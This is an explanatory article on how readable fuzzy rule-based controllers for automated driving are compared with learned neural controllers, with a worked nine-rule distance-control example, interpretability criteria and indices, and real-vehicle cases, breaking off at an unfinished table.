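# Interpretability of fuzzy rule-based controllers for automated driving compared with learned controllers

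## What is a fuzzy driving controller, and what would it mean to understand one?

A fuzzy rule-based controller is software that computes its commands from IF-THEN rules in ordinary words, such as "if the gap is short and the car ahead is getting closer, brake firmly". The rules rely on fuzzy logic, a kind of mathematics that lets a word like "short" apply to a measurement to some degree instead of wholly or not at all. Several rules can therefore apply at once, and the controller blends their conclusions into one command. Engineers have put such controllers into cement kilns, trains, washing machines and cars since the 1970s. In automated driving, a fuzzy controller can steer, brake or keep its distance from the car ahead.

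Advocates of fuzzy driving controllers claim not only that they perform well but that a person can read their rules and understand what the car will do, which nobody can do by reading a neural network's weights. Whether they are right depends on what the controller contains and on what "understand" means.

### Where the controller sits

Engineers usually divide an automated vehicle's software into three stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar signals into a description of the surroundings, such as where the lane runs and that a car is 32 metres ahead. Planning chooses what the vehicle should do over the next few seconds, such as stay in the lane and follow that car at 37 metres. Control turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second, and corrects for wind, slopes and anything else that pushes the car off the plan.

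A fuzzy driving controller receives a handful of numbers rather than an image. The simplest case is adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and a safe gap to the car ahead. Its controller takes in the gap and the difference in speed between the two cars and returns an acceleration, which a lower-level loop converts into engine torque or brake pressure.

Most fuzzy driving controllers work at this last stage or do a small part of the planning. Neural networks do much of the perception in current automated vehicles, and in many of them the planning too. Comparing "fuzzy" with "neural" can therefore easily mean comparing a system that does a small job with one that does a much larger job. Even a readable rule about short gaps doesn't help when the radar has measured the gap wrongly.

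### Sets, rules and blending

A fuzzy set is a set to which a value can belong to a degree between 0 and 1, and its membership function is the curve that gives this degree for every value. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) used the example of real numbers much greater than 1, a class with no sharp boundary, and suggested grades of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He acknowledged that the curve is precise but subjective, since somebody has to draw it. He also insisted that the grade is not statistical. If a gap is "short" to degree 0.25, its length is known exactly, and 0.25 describes how well the word "short" fits that length, not the probability that the gap is short.

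A linguistic term is the word attached to a fuzzy set. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990), a survey of the field's first two decades, illustrates the idea with road speeds, where "slow" means below about 40 mph, "moderate" means close to 55, and "fast" means above about 70. The curves overlap between these speeds, so a car at 47 mph is somewhat slow and somewhat moderate.

A rule joins such terms: IF the gap is Short AND the relative speed is Closing THEN accelerate at −3 m/s². The full list of rules is the rule base. Each rule has a rule strength, the degree from 0 to 1 to which the present measurements satisfy its conditions. When a rule has two conditions, the software has to combine two degrees into one. It can take the smaller degree, which is how Zadeh defined the intersection of two fuzzy sets, or multiply the two degrees, which is how he defined their product. Both methods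 are in use. Ojha, Abraham and Snášel (2019) write the rule strength as a product in *Heuristic Design of Fuzzy Inference Systems*, a review of thirty years of design methods.

The last step is defuzzification, which turns the combined conclusions of the rules into one number. In the simplest kind of system it is a weighted average. If rule *i* has strength *wᵢ* and concludes with the number *bᵢ*, then

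output = (*w₁b₁* + *w₂b₂* + …) / (*w₁* + *w₂* + …).

### A nine-rule example

The following distance controller is an invented one, for illustration only. Its first input is the gap error *e*, the actual gap minus the desired gap in metres, so that a negative value means the car is too close. Three fuzzy sets cover it:

- Short is 1 at −20 m or below and falls in a straight line to 0 at 0 m.
- Right is a triangle, 0 at −20 m, 1 at 0 m and 0 again at 20 m.
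- Long is 0 at 0 m and rises to 1 at 20 m or above.

The second input is the relative speed *r*, the lead car's speed minus one's own in m/s. Its sets, Closing, Steady and Opening, have the same shapes on the points −5, 0 and 5. Three terms for each input make nine combinations, and each has an acceleration in m/s²:

| Gap | Closing | Steady | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
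| Right | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Long | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Suppose the car is 5 metres too close and gaining on the lead car at 2 m/s, so *e* = −5 and *r* = −2. The gap is then Short to degree 0.25 and Right to degree 0.75. The relative speed is Closing to degree 0.4 and Steady to degree 0.6. Long and Opening are both at 0, which silences the five rules that use them. Four rules remain:

| Rule | Strength | Output | Contribution |
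|---|---|---|---|
| Short and Closing | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 | −3 | −0.300 |
| Short and Steady | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | −1.5 | −0.225 |
| Right and Closing | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | −1.5 | −0.450 |
| Right and Steady | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The strengths add up to 1, so the output is just the sum of the contributions: −0.975 m/s², a gentle touch of the brakes.

Sets with sharp borders would give a rougher ride. If the border between Short and Right were at −10 m and the border between Closing and Steady at −2.5 m/s, the command at *e* = −5 would stay at 0 until *r* passed −2.5, then drop at once to −1.5. With fuzzy sets, the command moves from −1.095 to −1.155 as *r* goes from −2.4 to −2.6.

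The controller's output depends on its membership functions and arithmetic as well as on the wording of its rules. Using the smaller membership instead of the product, with every rule unchanged, gives −1.15 m/s² in the same situation. A reader who has only the table of rules cannot tell which of the two values the car will use.

When the gap is between 0 and 20 metres too short and the car is closing at no more than 5 m/s, the four active rules blend into an ordinary linear control law, exactly 0.075*e* + 0.3*r*. Putting in −5 and −2 again gives −0.975. In the other three corners of the table, the rules add a small term in the product of *e* and *r*, which makes the law slightly nonlinear. Kober and Babuška (2018), in *Lecture 2* of a course on knowledge-based control at Delft, show more generally that rules with triangular sets and single-number conclusions can reproduce a linear function.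 Lee likewise noted that a fuzzy controller contains the conventional PID controller (which reacts to an error, its sum over time and its rate of change) as a special case. Some readers will find the example's rules easier to understand than the equivalent two-term formula, though a control engineer may well prefer the formula where it applies.

### Mamdani and Takagi-Sugeno systems

Each of the nine rules concludes with a number, which makes the example the simplest kind of Takagi-Sugeno system. Rules in a Takagi-Sugeno system can also conclude with a formula in the inputs, while rules in a Mamdani system conclude with fuzzy sets.

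A Mamdani version of the top-left rule would end "THEN brake firmly", where "brake firmly" is a curve over accelerations, centred perhaps on −3 m/s². The software cuts that curve off at a height equal to the rule's strength, or scales it down by that strength. It then overlays the resulting curves from all the active rules and reduces the combined shape to one number, often its centre of gravity. Both halves of a Mamdani rule are in words, but turning those words into a command takes an extra step.

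In its fuller form, a Takagi-Sugeno rule might read "IF the gap is Short THEN accelerate at 0.1*e* + 0.4*r*". Each rule is then a small linear controller for one region, and the rule strengths blend each controller gradually into the next. Ojha and colleagues say that Mamdani rules are easier to interpret, while Takagi-Sugeno rules approximate better. The textbook chapter *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems* also calls Takagi-Sugeno systems less intuitive, but notes that they allow stability proofs for certain closed loops, in which the controller and vehicle act on each other over time. It treats Mamdani systems as special cases of Takagi-Sugeno systems.

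A test similar to the nine-rule example supports the claim about accuracy. *Mamdani vs. Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Inference Systems* (2023) used the relative velocity and spacing between two cars as inputs, with five terms ranging from "negative big" to "positive big". Its fuzzy systems corrected the position of a simulated following car, under added noise, to match a model based on recorded traffic. Both types worked, but the Takagi–Sugeno system matched the model more closely. The experiment did not test whether people could read either system.

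For readability, whether a rule's output is a constant or a formula seems to matter more than which of the two families the rule belongs to. "Accelerate at −3" is hardly harder to understand than "brake firmly", and it is more precise. "Accelerate at 0.1*e* + 0.4*r*" is harder, because the reader has to do arithmetic just to learn whether the rule brakes.

### How a neural controller gets its output

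A neural controller for the same job takes the same two numbers as input. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. It does this many times side by side, feeds all the results into a second layer of the same kind, and computes the acceleration as a final weighted sum. A modest network with two layers of 64 units has 4,417 weights and offsets, while the nine-rule controller has fifteen numbers, made up of nine outputs and six points that fix the sets. Anyone can print out the network's 4,417 numbers, but none has a word attached, and changing one can alter the output over wide stretches of the input range.

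The network is a learned controller because its weights come from training, which adjusts them step by step until the outputs match recorded driving or earn a high reward in simulation. A fuzzy controller can also be learned, and many are, because "fuzzy" describes the form of the calculation, not where its numbers came from. The same training could set the nine outputs in the table, or shift the points where Short begins and ends. Takagi and Sugeno's 1985 paper, *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, introduced their type of rule and a method for identifying a system from its input and output data. Lee listed four sources of rules: the knowledge of experts, the recorded actions of human operators, a fuzzy model of the process, and learning. In 1990 there was no systematic procedure for designing a fuzzy controller, so even hand-written ones needed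 trial and error. The advocates' claim is most plausible for a small rule base that a person wrote, and it does not automatically carry over to a large one that an algorithm fitted.

### Three things called interpretability

Interpretability is how well a person can work out what a controller will do, and why, by examining the controller itself. The term covers at least three abilities, and a controller can allow one without the others.

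A person may want to know why the car braked at about 1 m/s² at a particular moment. The table of four active rules is a complete and faithful answer, because it shows the rules that produced the command. It still takes some care to read, since the strongest rule, Right and Steady at 0.45, contributes nothing to the braking, and the largest share comes from Right and Closing. At *e* = −10 and *r* = −2.5, all four rules have strength 0.25, so no single rule is "the reason". One can write out the arithmetic of a neural controller in the same way, but the result is a list of several thousand unnamed products.

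Predicting what the controller will do in a new case is a different skill. If a car is 40 metres too close and closing at 10 m/s, both inputs lie beyond the outermost points of their sets, so only the rule for Short and Closing applies, and a reader of the nine rules can predict an acceleration of −3 m/s². The reader can also see that this controller will never brake harder than that. Running the controller on the new case would not demonstrate this skill, because one can run a neural network just as easily.

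Predicting what the car will do is much harder. In the earlier example, the car is 5 metres too close and closing at 2 m/s. If the lead car holds its speed, the desired gap stays fixed and the brakes respond at once, the gap keeps shrinking for about 2.6 seconds, until the car is about 7.4 metres too close, and then begins to open. We can derive this from the linear law above with a little calculus, but not by reading the nine rules, which give one output for each input and contain nothing about time.

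The remaining ability is to grasp the controller as a whole, which means knowing its general policy and noticing if part of it is missing or odd. This is possible with nine rules, because the numbers in the table rise from the top left to the bottom right and stay between −3 and 1.5, and a wrong sign would stand out. With five inputs and three terms each, a full table has 243 rules. If the sets overlap as they do in the example, at most 32 of those rules are active at any moment, so a patient person could still follow any single decision, but few people could keep all 243 in mind. Designers often respond by splitting a large rule base into connected smaller ones, and a person then has to understand both the smaller rule bases and the connections between them.

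Evidence of one kind of understanding is not necessarily evidence of another. An experiment in which people correctly trace one braking decision does not show that they could predict the next one. The number of rules, the most common measure of simplicity, is mainly relevant to whether people can grasp the controller as a whole.

### From Zadeh's paper to production cars

Zadeh's 1965 paper on fuzzy sets was about classification, not control. The first fuzzy controller came out of a machine learning project at Queen Mary College in London, where Ebrahim Mamdani and his student Sedrak Assilian wanted a program to learn to run a small steam engine. Starting from nothing, the program failed to learn before the engine ran out of water, so they gave it initial rules from a human operator, using Zadeh's fuzzy sets to translate the operator's words. *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a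 Fuzzy Logic Controller* (Mamdani and Assilian, 1999), a reprint of their 1975 paper, reports that these verbal rules worked far better than expected on their own. Mamdani and Assilian dropped learning, the original aim, from the experiment.

Michio Sugeno in Tokyo applied fuzzy control to vehicles. Lee's survey lists Sugeno and Murakami's 1984 parking control for a model car as a milestone, and describes a "fuzzy car" of Sugeno's that people could train to park by itself. Learned fuzzy driving is therefore nearly as old as fuzzy driving. Maeda and Murakami (1985), in *Speed Control of Automobile by Fuzzy Logic Controller*, tested a fuzzy cruise control on the road in a full-size car, a 1970 Toyopet Crown with an onboard microcomputer. Its inputs were the speed error and the first and second differences of that error, and it was meant to hold a constant speed, tire the driver less and save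 petrol.

Work on guiding vehicles along a road gathered pace from about 1990. In 1991, Thomas Hessburg and Masayoshi Tomizuka of the University of California, Berkeley, published a fuzzy lane-tracking controller, the most relevant early case here. The nine-rule example controls the pedals, whereas a lane-tracking controller turns the car's position and motion relative to the lane into a steering command. Its designer has to write rules for what a driver does without thinking. Engineers in Japan were also developing fuzzy steering for automatic driving on a test course. *The Development Tool for the Real-Time Fuzzy Control System on a Vehicle* describes their software, which displayed inputs, outputs and membership grades while the controller ran. A moving vehicle needed fast inference, unlike most fuzzy products of the time, which had few inputs and rules and did not need to run quickly.

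Fuzzy control reached production cars mostly in automatic transmissions. The Deseret News reported in 1993 that General Motors' Saturn division already used fuzzy logic in its automatic cars and that Mitsubishi was about to bring it to America in the redesigned Galant. The Mitsubishi transmission used throttle opening, vehicle speed and brake use as inputs. If the driver hardly touched the throttle but the car gained speed and the brakes came on several times in quick succession, the car was probably going downhill, so the transmission shifted down a gear. There is some test evidence that the approach worked. *A Study on Adaptive Automatic Transmission Control* (Tani, Yamada and Yoshida, 1992) reports fewer gear changes and less braking by the driver on mountain-type roads.

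The remaining evidence is weaker. A Honda patent application, *Vehicle automatic transmission control system* by Arai, Matsui and Yamamoto, bases its fuzzy rules on the judgments of an expert driver in a manual car, but a patent application is evidence that a system was developed, not that it was sold. *Fuzzy Logic in Automotive Engineering*, a trade article, reports that Nissan and Mitsubishi shipped cars with fuzzy anti-lock brakes in the 1990s, which is plausible, but the article promotes the method and is therefore weak evidence. None of these accounts shows a fuzzy controller steering a production car or controlling its following distance. Such a car may have existed, since manufacturers seldom publish details of their control software, but the large research literature on fuzzy driving doesn't indicate what production cars use.

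Automated driving has moved towards neural planners. Tesla said that version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city-street driving with a single neural network trained on video clips. Research systems such as UniAD, from 2023, train perception, prediction and planning together. UniAD outputs a planned path, which a separate controller must turn into steering and braking. A fuzzy controller could therefore work in the same car as a neural planner. Its rules would explain how the car followed the path, but not why the planner produced that path.

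## What can a person learn by reading a small rule base?

The nine-rule distance controller is close to the best case for advocates of fuzzy control. It has two inputs, one person wrote it, and the whole rule base fits in a small table. Before the car moves, an engineer who has to approve the controller can check the table for missing rules, contradictions and wrong signs. They can then plot the output and, after a test drive, trace a particular braking event back to the rules. Most of these steps work well, but the tracing can mislead even a careful reader.

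### Coverage and contradictions

A rule base is complete if it has a rule for every combination of terms. The example's table is complete because it has no empty cell. The sets must also cover every input value. If Short ended at −10 m and Right began at −8 m, the table would look the same, but no rule would apply at a gap error of −9 m, and the weighted average would be 0 divided by 0. NI, a maker of measurement and control systems, tells users of its fuzzy-control software to specify a default output for when no rule is active.

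A missing rule can also make the controller behave badly without causing an error. Deleting Right and Steady changes the braking even though that rule outputs 0. At *e* = −5 and *r* = −2, the strengths of the other three rules add up to only 0.55, and dividing the same total of −0.975 by 0.55 gives −1.77 m/s². The car would brake almost twice as hard as it would with all four rules.

The table cannot contain outright contradictions, because each cell holds one number. In a list of rules written as sentences, however, "Short and Closing" might lead to −3 near the top and to 0 forty lines further down. The software would average the two without warning and command −1.5 in the situation that calls for the hardest braking. NI recommends the table layout for finding contradictions and illustrates it with 35 rules for manoeuvring a vehicle, but warns that the layout is practical only for small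 rule bases. Five inputs with three terms each would need 27 tables of nine cells.

### Direction and the control surface

The accelerations should increase from left to right along each row, because a car needs to brake less when the lead car is pulling away. They should also increase from top to bottom in each column, because a car needs to brake less when the gap is longer. All twelve neighbouring pairs, six along the rows and six along the columns, are in the right order.

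Those twelve comparisons cover every possible pair of measurements, not just the nine cells. The fuzzy sets have straight sides, their membership degrees add up to 1, and the controller multiplies degrees to get rule strengths. The output between four neighbouring cells is therefore a smooth blend of their values, and if those values rise in one direction, the output between them does too. This argument does not automatically apply to a controller that takes the smaller degree instead of multiplying. There is no comparably short check for a network with 4,417 weights.

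If the author had typed 1.5 instead of −1.5 for Right and Closing, the Closing column would read −3, 1.5, 0, and a reader would spot the mistake in seconds. With that mistake, the command at *e* = −5 and *r* = −2 would be −0.075 m/s², so the car would barely slow down. A braking value that is only too weak is harder to catch. If Short and Closing had −2 instead of −3, all twelve comparisons would still come out right. Whether 3 m/s² is enough depends on the brakes, the road and the traffic, and a reader has to learn about those elsewhere.

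The control surface is the plot of the output against both inputs. For this controller it has four patches, which meet along the lines *e* = 0 and *r* = 0, and each patch has its own formula:

| Gap error *e* (m) | Relative speed *r* (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| −20 to 0 | −5 to 0 | 0.075*e* + 0.3*r* |
| −20 to 0 | 0 to 5 | 0.075*e* + 0.2*r* − 0.005*er* |
| 0 to 20 | −5 to 0 | 0.05*e* + 0.3*r* − 0.005*er* |
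| 0 to 20 | 0 to 5 | 0.05*e* + 0.2*r* − 0.005*er* |

The plot shows features that are easy to overlook in the table. It is steeper on the braking side, where each metre of error changes the command by 0.075 m/s² at equal speeds, compared with 0.05 when the gap is too long. It is flat beyond the outermost points of the sets, so if the gap is exactly right, the controller brakes at 1.5 m/s² whether the car is closing at 5 m/s or at 15. An engineer would want to know why. When the car is 10 metres too close but the lead car is pulling away at 2 m/s, the controller still brakes, at 0.25 m/s², as some drivers would, though others would coast. Few readers of the table would expect any braking there, because the cell for Short and Opening contains 0.

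Anyone can plot the output of a two-input neural network in the same way, and the plot would show its flat areas and bumps equally well. With more inputs, the reader of either kind of controller has to hold some inputs fixed and look at slices. Unlike the network, the fuzzy controller links the surface back to the table, so if one part of the surface looks wrong, the reader can find the cell responsible and change it without disturbing distant parts.

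### Which rules made the car brake?

The natural shortcut of reporting only the strongest rule can give a misleading explanation of a braking event. At *e* = −5 and *r* = −2, the strongest rule is Right and Steady, whose conclusion is to hold speed. A passenger given this explanation while the car was braking would think that either the controller or the explanation was broken.

Reporting each rule's contribution instead of its strength fixes this problem. A rule's contribution is its strength times its output, divided by the sum of all the strengths (1 here). The Right and Closing rule supplies 46% of the braking, Short and Closing 31%, and Short and Steady 23%.

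Contributions also need careful interpretation, because they are measured from an acceleration of zero. Right and Steady contributes nothing by this measure, yet without it the car would have braked harder, at 1.77 m/s². The other three rules explain why the car braked at all, but explaining why it braked so gently requires Right and Steady too. A faithful explanation therefore lists every active rule with its strength and output. For a passenger, one could shorten it to "the gap was a little short and the car was closing on the one ahead", which is true and doesn't single out one rule.

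### Nine rules or two coefficients

The linear formula for the patch where both inputs are negative takes only a few lines to derive. Write *s* for the degree to which the gap is Short and *c* for the degree to which the relative speed is Closing. Within the patch, *s* = −*e*/20 and *c* = −*r*/5, while the degrees of Right and Steady are 1 − *s* and 1 − *c*. The strengths add up to 1, so the output is

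*a* = −3*sc* − 1.5*s*(1 − *c*) − 1.5(1 − *s*)*c* + 0 × (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*).

Multiplying out gives −3*sc* + 1.5*sc* + 1.5*sc*, which is zero, and leaves

*a* = −1.5*s* − 1.5*c* = 0.075*e* + 0.3*r*.

The product terms cancel because the cells on one diagonal, −3 and 0, have the same sum as those on the other, −1.5 and −1.5. A reader can therefore spot linear patches by comparing the diagonal sums. In each of the other three patches the sums differ by 0.5, so a product term remains.

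The formula also shows how much of the braking comes from each input. At *e* = −5 and *r* = −2, the gap accounts for 0.375 m/s² and the difference in speed for 0.6 m/s². The list of active rules does not show this split directly, because each of the four rules combines both inputs.

A control engineer could reasonably say that the words in the four rules add very little to the formula's two coefficients here. The formula is shorter than the rules, and dividing 0.3 by 0.075 shows that closing 1 m/s faster has the same effect on braking as being 4 metres closer. The formula can also be put into plain words: the car brakes by 0.075 m/s² for every metre it is too close, and by another 0.3 m/s² for every metre per second of closing speed.

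A defender of the rules can reply that they record what the designer intended in a form that a non-engineer can dispute. A driving instructor might look at the cell for Long and Closing, where the output is 0, and object that she would already be slowing down a little at that point. Changing the cell to −0.5 would meet her objection. Making the same correction in the formulas means deleting the term −0.005*er* from the third line of the table of patches, which a driving instructor would not think to request.

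This reply seems right but incomplete, because the instructor also has to know what the words mean. "Long" applies fully only when the gap is at least 20 metres longer than desired. "Steady" still applies to degree 0.6 when the car is closing at 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h. Without the membership functions, she and the designer could agree on every rule and still expect the car to behave differently. The words are most useful to people deciding how the car should behave, and the formula is most useful to people calculating what it will do.

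### Criteria for a readable rule base

Researchers on fuzzy systems have tried to turn such considerations into general criteria. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, reviewed the proposals and sorted them into two families. Complexity criteria count things, on the assumption that people understand a smaller system more easily. Meaning criteria, which the review calls semantic, concern whether the words and rules make sense. Both families apply to the rules as well as to the fuzzy sets. Most of them are easy to check on the nine-rule controller:

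| Family | Criterion | Nine-rule controller |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules | 9 |
| Complexity | Number of conditions in all rules | 18 |
| Complexity | Number of inputs | 2 |
| Complexity | Number of fuzzy sets | 3 per input |
| Meaning | Similar conditions lead to similar conclusions | Neighbouring cells differ by at most 1.5 m/s² |
| Meaning | Few rules are active at once | At most 4 |
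| Meaning | Every value belongs to some set | Yes |
| Meaning | Every set reaches degree 1 somewhere | Yes |
| Meaning | Sets of one input are easy to tell apart | Peaks 20 m and 5 m/s apart |
| Meaning | Degrees add up to about 1 at every value | Exactly 1 |

The terms should also follow the order of the values, so that Right lies between Short and Long. This order is obvious to a person drawing the sets, but an algorithm that generates them may not keep it.

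Gacto and colleagues found that most research used the complexity criteria, above all the number of rules. They considered the total number of conditions a more complete measure because it reflects both the number and length of the rules. They found no widely accepted measures for the meaning criteria. The review also lists "cointension", which is high when the rules relate inputs to outputs much as the system they describe does. Checking this for a controller that is supposed to drive like a person would require recordings of people driving.

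The criteria can conflict. Fewer sets per input mean fewer rules, but each word must then cover a wider range of values. Galende, Gacto and colleagues (2014) concluded that no single measure was enough and that an assessment should include the complexity and meaning of both the rules and the sets. They added that the method the software uses to combine the rules affects what each rule means in practice, and they knew of no earlier measure that took this into account. In the nine-rule example, this is the choice between multiplying two degrees and taking the smaller. They also quote a definition by Bodenhofer and Bauer, under which a system is interpretable if a person can estimate its behaviour by reading the rule base alone. Even the nine-rule controller meets that definition only roughly if it is taken literally.

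### The Nauck index

The Nauck index compresses several of these criteria into one number between 0 and 1, where a higher number is supposed to mean a more interpretable system. Nauck (2003), in *Measuring interpretability in rule-based classification systems*, designed it for systems that sort things into classes. Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, in *Interpretability Indices for Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, apply it to fuzzy systems in general by counting the fuzzy sets of the output where Nauck's index deals with classes. It is the product of three parts:

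- Complexity is the number of output sets divided by the total number of conditions in all the rules.
- Coverage starts from the sum *h* of all the degrees at each value of an input with *p* sets. The score at that value is *h* if *h* lies between 0 and 1, and (*p* − *h*)/(*p* − 1) otherwise. Coverage is the average score over the input's range and then over the inputs.
- Partition is 1/(*p* − 1), again averaged over the inputs.

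The index has to be adapted for the nine-rule controller, because the controller's conclusions are numbers, not sets. If each of its five different outputs (−3, −1.5, 0, 1 and 1.5) counts as a class, complexity is 5/18. Coverage is 1, because the membership degrees add up to 1 at every value. Partition is 1/(3 − 1), or 0.5. The index is therefore 5/18 × 1 × 0.5, or about 0.14. For comparison, Razak and colleagues calculate 0.5 for a three-rule textbook example that sets a waiter's tip from the quality of the service, and 0.011 for an 81-rule controller that balances a seesaw.

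An index like this can serve as a rough warning that a rule base is getting long, but it has serious faults as a measure of whether anyone could understand the controller. The typing error that turned −1.5 into 1.5 leaves the index at 0.14, because the table still contains the same five values. Shuffling the nine outputs at random, or swapping the words "Short" and "Long", would also leave it unchanged.

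Other changes move the index in the wrong direction. If all nine cells had different outputs, the table would be harder to remember, but complexity would be 9/18 and the index would rise to 0.25. In a classification task, the problem fixes the number of classes, so dividing that number by the number of conditions gives shorter rules a higher score. The designer of a controller chooses how many different outputs to use, and can raise the index by adding more.

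Removing the middle terms raises the index further. With only Short and Long for the gap, only Closing and Opening for the speed, and the four corner values of the old table, the index is 3/8 × 1 × 1, or about 0.38. But despite its much better index, this controller brakes when it doesn't need to. When the gap is exactly right and both cars are travelling at the same speed, all four rules have strength 0.25, and their average is a deceleration of almost 0.4 m/s².

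An index can also fail to match the understanding of the people it is meant to predict. Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez started from the view that interpretability is the main advantage of fuzzy systems, but that a system is interpretable only if its designers respect certain constraints. In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (2009), they tested the most common indices against a web poll, and the answers varied so widely that they judged a numerical index insufficient. Razak and colleagues likewise call for experiments with real users to find the right index value for a system.

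### Fuzzy rules in real vehicles

Spain's AUTOPIA programme built fuzzy controllers with no more rules than the invented example and used them to drive real vehicles. *Using Fuzzy Logic in Automated Vehicle Control* (Naranjo, González and colleagues, 2007) describes two electric Citroën Berlingo vans with motors on the steering column and brake pedal, electronic throttle control, and satellite positioning accurate to centimetres. Two rules control the steering, four the throttle and three the brake, and the article prints all nine in full.

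The steering rules turn the wheel to the right if the van is left of its path or points too far left, and to the left in the mirror-image case. Both rules apply when the van is left of the path but already heading back towards it. One then calls for a right turn and the other for a left turn, and blending them keeps the van from swinging across the path. An inspector who looked only for conflicting conclusions might mistake this for an error.

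The same two rules apply on straight roads and bends, but the fuzzy sets that define their terms differ. The sets for sideways error span 0.8 metres to either side of the path on a straight road and several metres on a bend. The team also limited steering on straights to 2.5% of the wheel's range to prevent accidents. They chose the sets by experiment, comparing the van's behaviour with human driving and making corrections until the system performed acceptably. A reader can tell from the two rules which way the wheel will turn, but to work out how far, they must also know the sets and which group of them is in use.

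The wording of the pedal rules can mislead a reader. One rule concludes with "Throttle up" when the van is going too fast. "Up" refers to the pedal, so the rule releases the accelerator, but a reader who doesn't know this could think it makes the van go faster. Checking for missing rules also shows that the throttle has rules for both positive and negative acceleration, while the brake has one only for negative acceleration, which releases the pedal. Naranjo and colleagues explain that they made the sets for the two pedals different because cars brake and accelerate differently and because the pedals have to work together. The brake rule for positive acceleration may well have been left out deliberately for the same reason, but a reader of the nine rules cannot be sure.

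The nine fuzzy rules do not cover some of the van's most important decisions, so a reader cannot work out from them when it will pull out to overtake. The van overtakes by following a flowchart with sharp thresholds. For example, it leaves lane-change mode once it is within 0.8 metres of its new path and 2 degrees of the right direction.

The team ran all of these experiments on a private circuit. In the distance-keeping test, one van followed the other through stop-and-go traffic at up to about 30 km/h, aiming for a two-second gap, while the vans exchanged their positions by radio. Naranjo and colleagues write that the controllers "perfectly mimic human driving behavior". Their evidence for distance keeping is weaker than that claim, because they plot the vans' speeds, gap and pedal use without comparing them with a human driver's. They value fuzzy rules mainly as a way to put human driving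 knowledge into a controller, and they did not test whether other people could recover that knowledge by reading the rules.

*Low-Speed Longitudinal Controllers for Mass-Produced Cars* (Milanés, Villagrá and colleagues, including Carlos González of the AUTOPIA team, 2012) compares four controllers on a petrol Citroën C3 Pluriel at very low speeds, where the car's response is highly nonlinear. The study tested a fuzzy controller based on human experience, two PI-type controllers (PID without the rate-of-change term) and a fuzzy system that adapts using a network.

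Fuzzy distance control has also been used in ordinary traffic. *Adaptive fuzzy control for driver assistance in car-following* describes an experimental vehicle that advised its driver through an active accelerator and brake pedal. Its fuzzy controller had separate components for different driving situations, and each component covered a range of behaviours so that the system could adapt to the driver. An engineer explaining one of its braking events would need to know the rules, which component was in use, and the settings it had reached for that driver.

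## What does splitting a rule base into connected subsystems gain and cost?

The rule bases examined so far are short because they have few inputs. The nine-rule controller, for example, has no inputs for rain, bends or the driver's preferences. Designers who want more inputs without a huge table often build a decomposed rule base, in which the output of one small rule base is an input of another. The connections give the reader more to understand, and they limit what the controller can do.

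### How the number of rules grows

A flat (unsplit) rule base needs a rule for every combination of input terms. With *m* terms on each of *n* inputs, that makes *mⁿ* rules, a growth researchers call rule explosion. Six inputs with five terms each need 5⁶, or 15,625 rules, which would take a person about 260 hours to check at one rule a minute.

The designer can instead build a chain of two-input subsystems. The first subsystem takes two of the inputs and has *m²* rules. Its output is an intermediate variable, which the next subsystem takes along with one new input, and so on until the inputs run out. A chain for *n* inputs has *n* − 1 subsystems, so if every intermediate variable also has *m* terms, the total is (*n* − 1)*m²* rules. For six inputs and five terms, this is 5 × 25 = 125. Razak, Abd Halim and colleagues (2019), in *An Exploratory Study of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems Approach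 in A Recommendation System*, credit the formula to a 1998 paper by Wang. Their own system, which advises students on careers, has five inputs with three terms each, and splitting cuts the number of rules from 243 to 36.

Splitting the rule base also leaves fewer rules to check when tracing a single decision. If at most two fuzzy sets overlap at any input value, up to 64 of the 15,625 rules in the flat rule base can be active at once. In the chain of five subsystems, at most four rules can be active in each, or 20 in total.

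This assumes that *m* terms are enough for an intermediate variable. Two inputs with five terms each have 25 combinations, so keeping them all distinct would take an intermediate variable with 25 terms, and the next one would need 125. The subsystems would then have 25, 125, 625, 3,125 and 15,625 rules, a total of 19,525, which is more than the flat rule base has. A decomposed rule base is small only because, from some point in the chain onwards, it treats many combinations as the same.

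### Serial, parallel and mixed layouts

Raju, Zhou and Kisner introduced hierarchical fuzzy control in 1991. Zaidi, Rokbani and Alimi (2014), in *Implementation of a Hierarchical fuzzy controller for a biped robot*, describe its general form, a serial layout in which the lowest level takes some of the inputs and each later level takes some new inputs plus the previous level's output. In a parallel layout, several subsystems process separate groups of inputs, and later subsystems combine their outputs. A mixed layout combines the two, for example by pairing some inputs at the start and adding the others one at a time.

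With two-input subsystems, the layout does not affect the rule count. Each subsystem replaces two quantities with one, so reducing six inputs to a single command always takes five subsystems. The layout does affect how many subsystems an input passes through before the output. In a serial chain, the first two inputs pass through all five. In a parallel layout that starts with three pairs, no input passes through more than three.

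The designer also has to decide which inputs to group together. Ojha and colleagues note that early work relied on expert knowledge for this. They also cite a 2002 review by Torra, which advises putting the preferred variables in the early stages. Zaidi and colleagues found that splitting creates a new design problem, because the outputs of the lower-level controllers have to be coordinated.

*Universal approximation by hierarchical fuzzy system with constraints on the fuzzy rule* (2003) proposes connecting layers differently, so that one layer's output appears only in the THEN-parts of the next layer's rules. Such a rule might be "IF the road is Wet THEN accelerate at 0.7 times the previous output". Its condition is easier to understand because it contains only a measured quantity, but its conclusion is a formula.

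### A cruise control in four parts

Simic (2022), in *Cascaded Fuzzy Logic for Adaptive Cruise Control*, published a complete design for an ACC controller with six inputs and a mostly serial layout. The inputs are the driving mode (Eco, Comfort or Sport), the weather on a scale from 0 for bad to 10 for good, the car's speed, the distance to the car ahead, the speed error and the steering angle. The speed error is the set speed minus the actual speed. Four subsystems turn these into two outputs:

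| Subsystem | Inputs, with number of terms | Output | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
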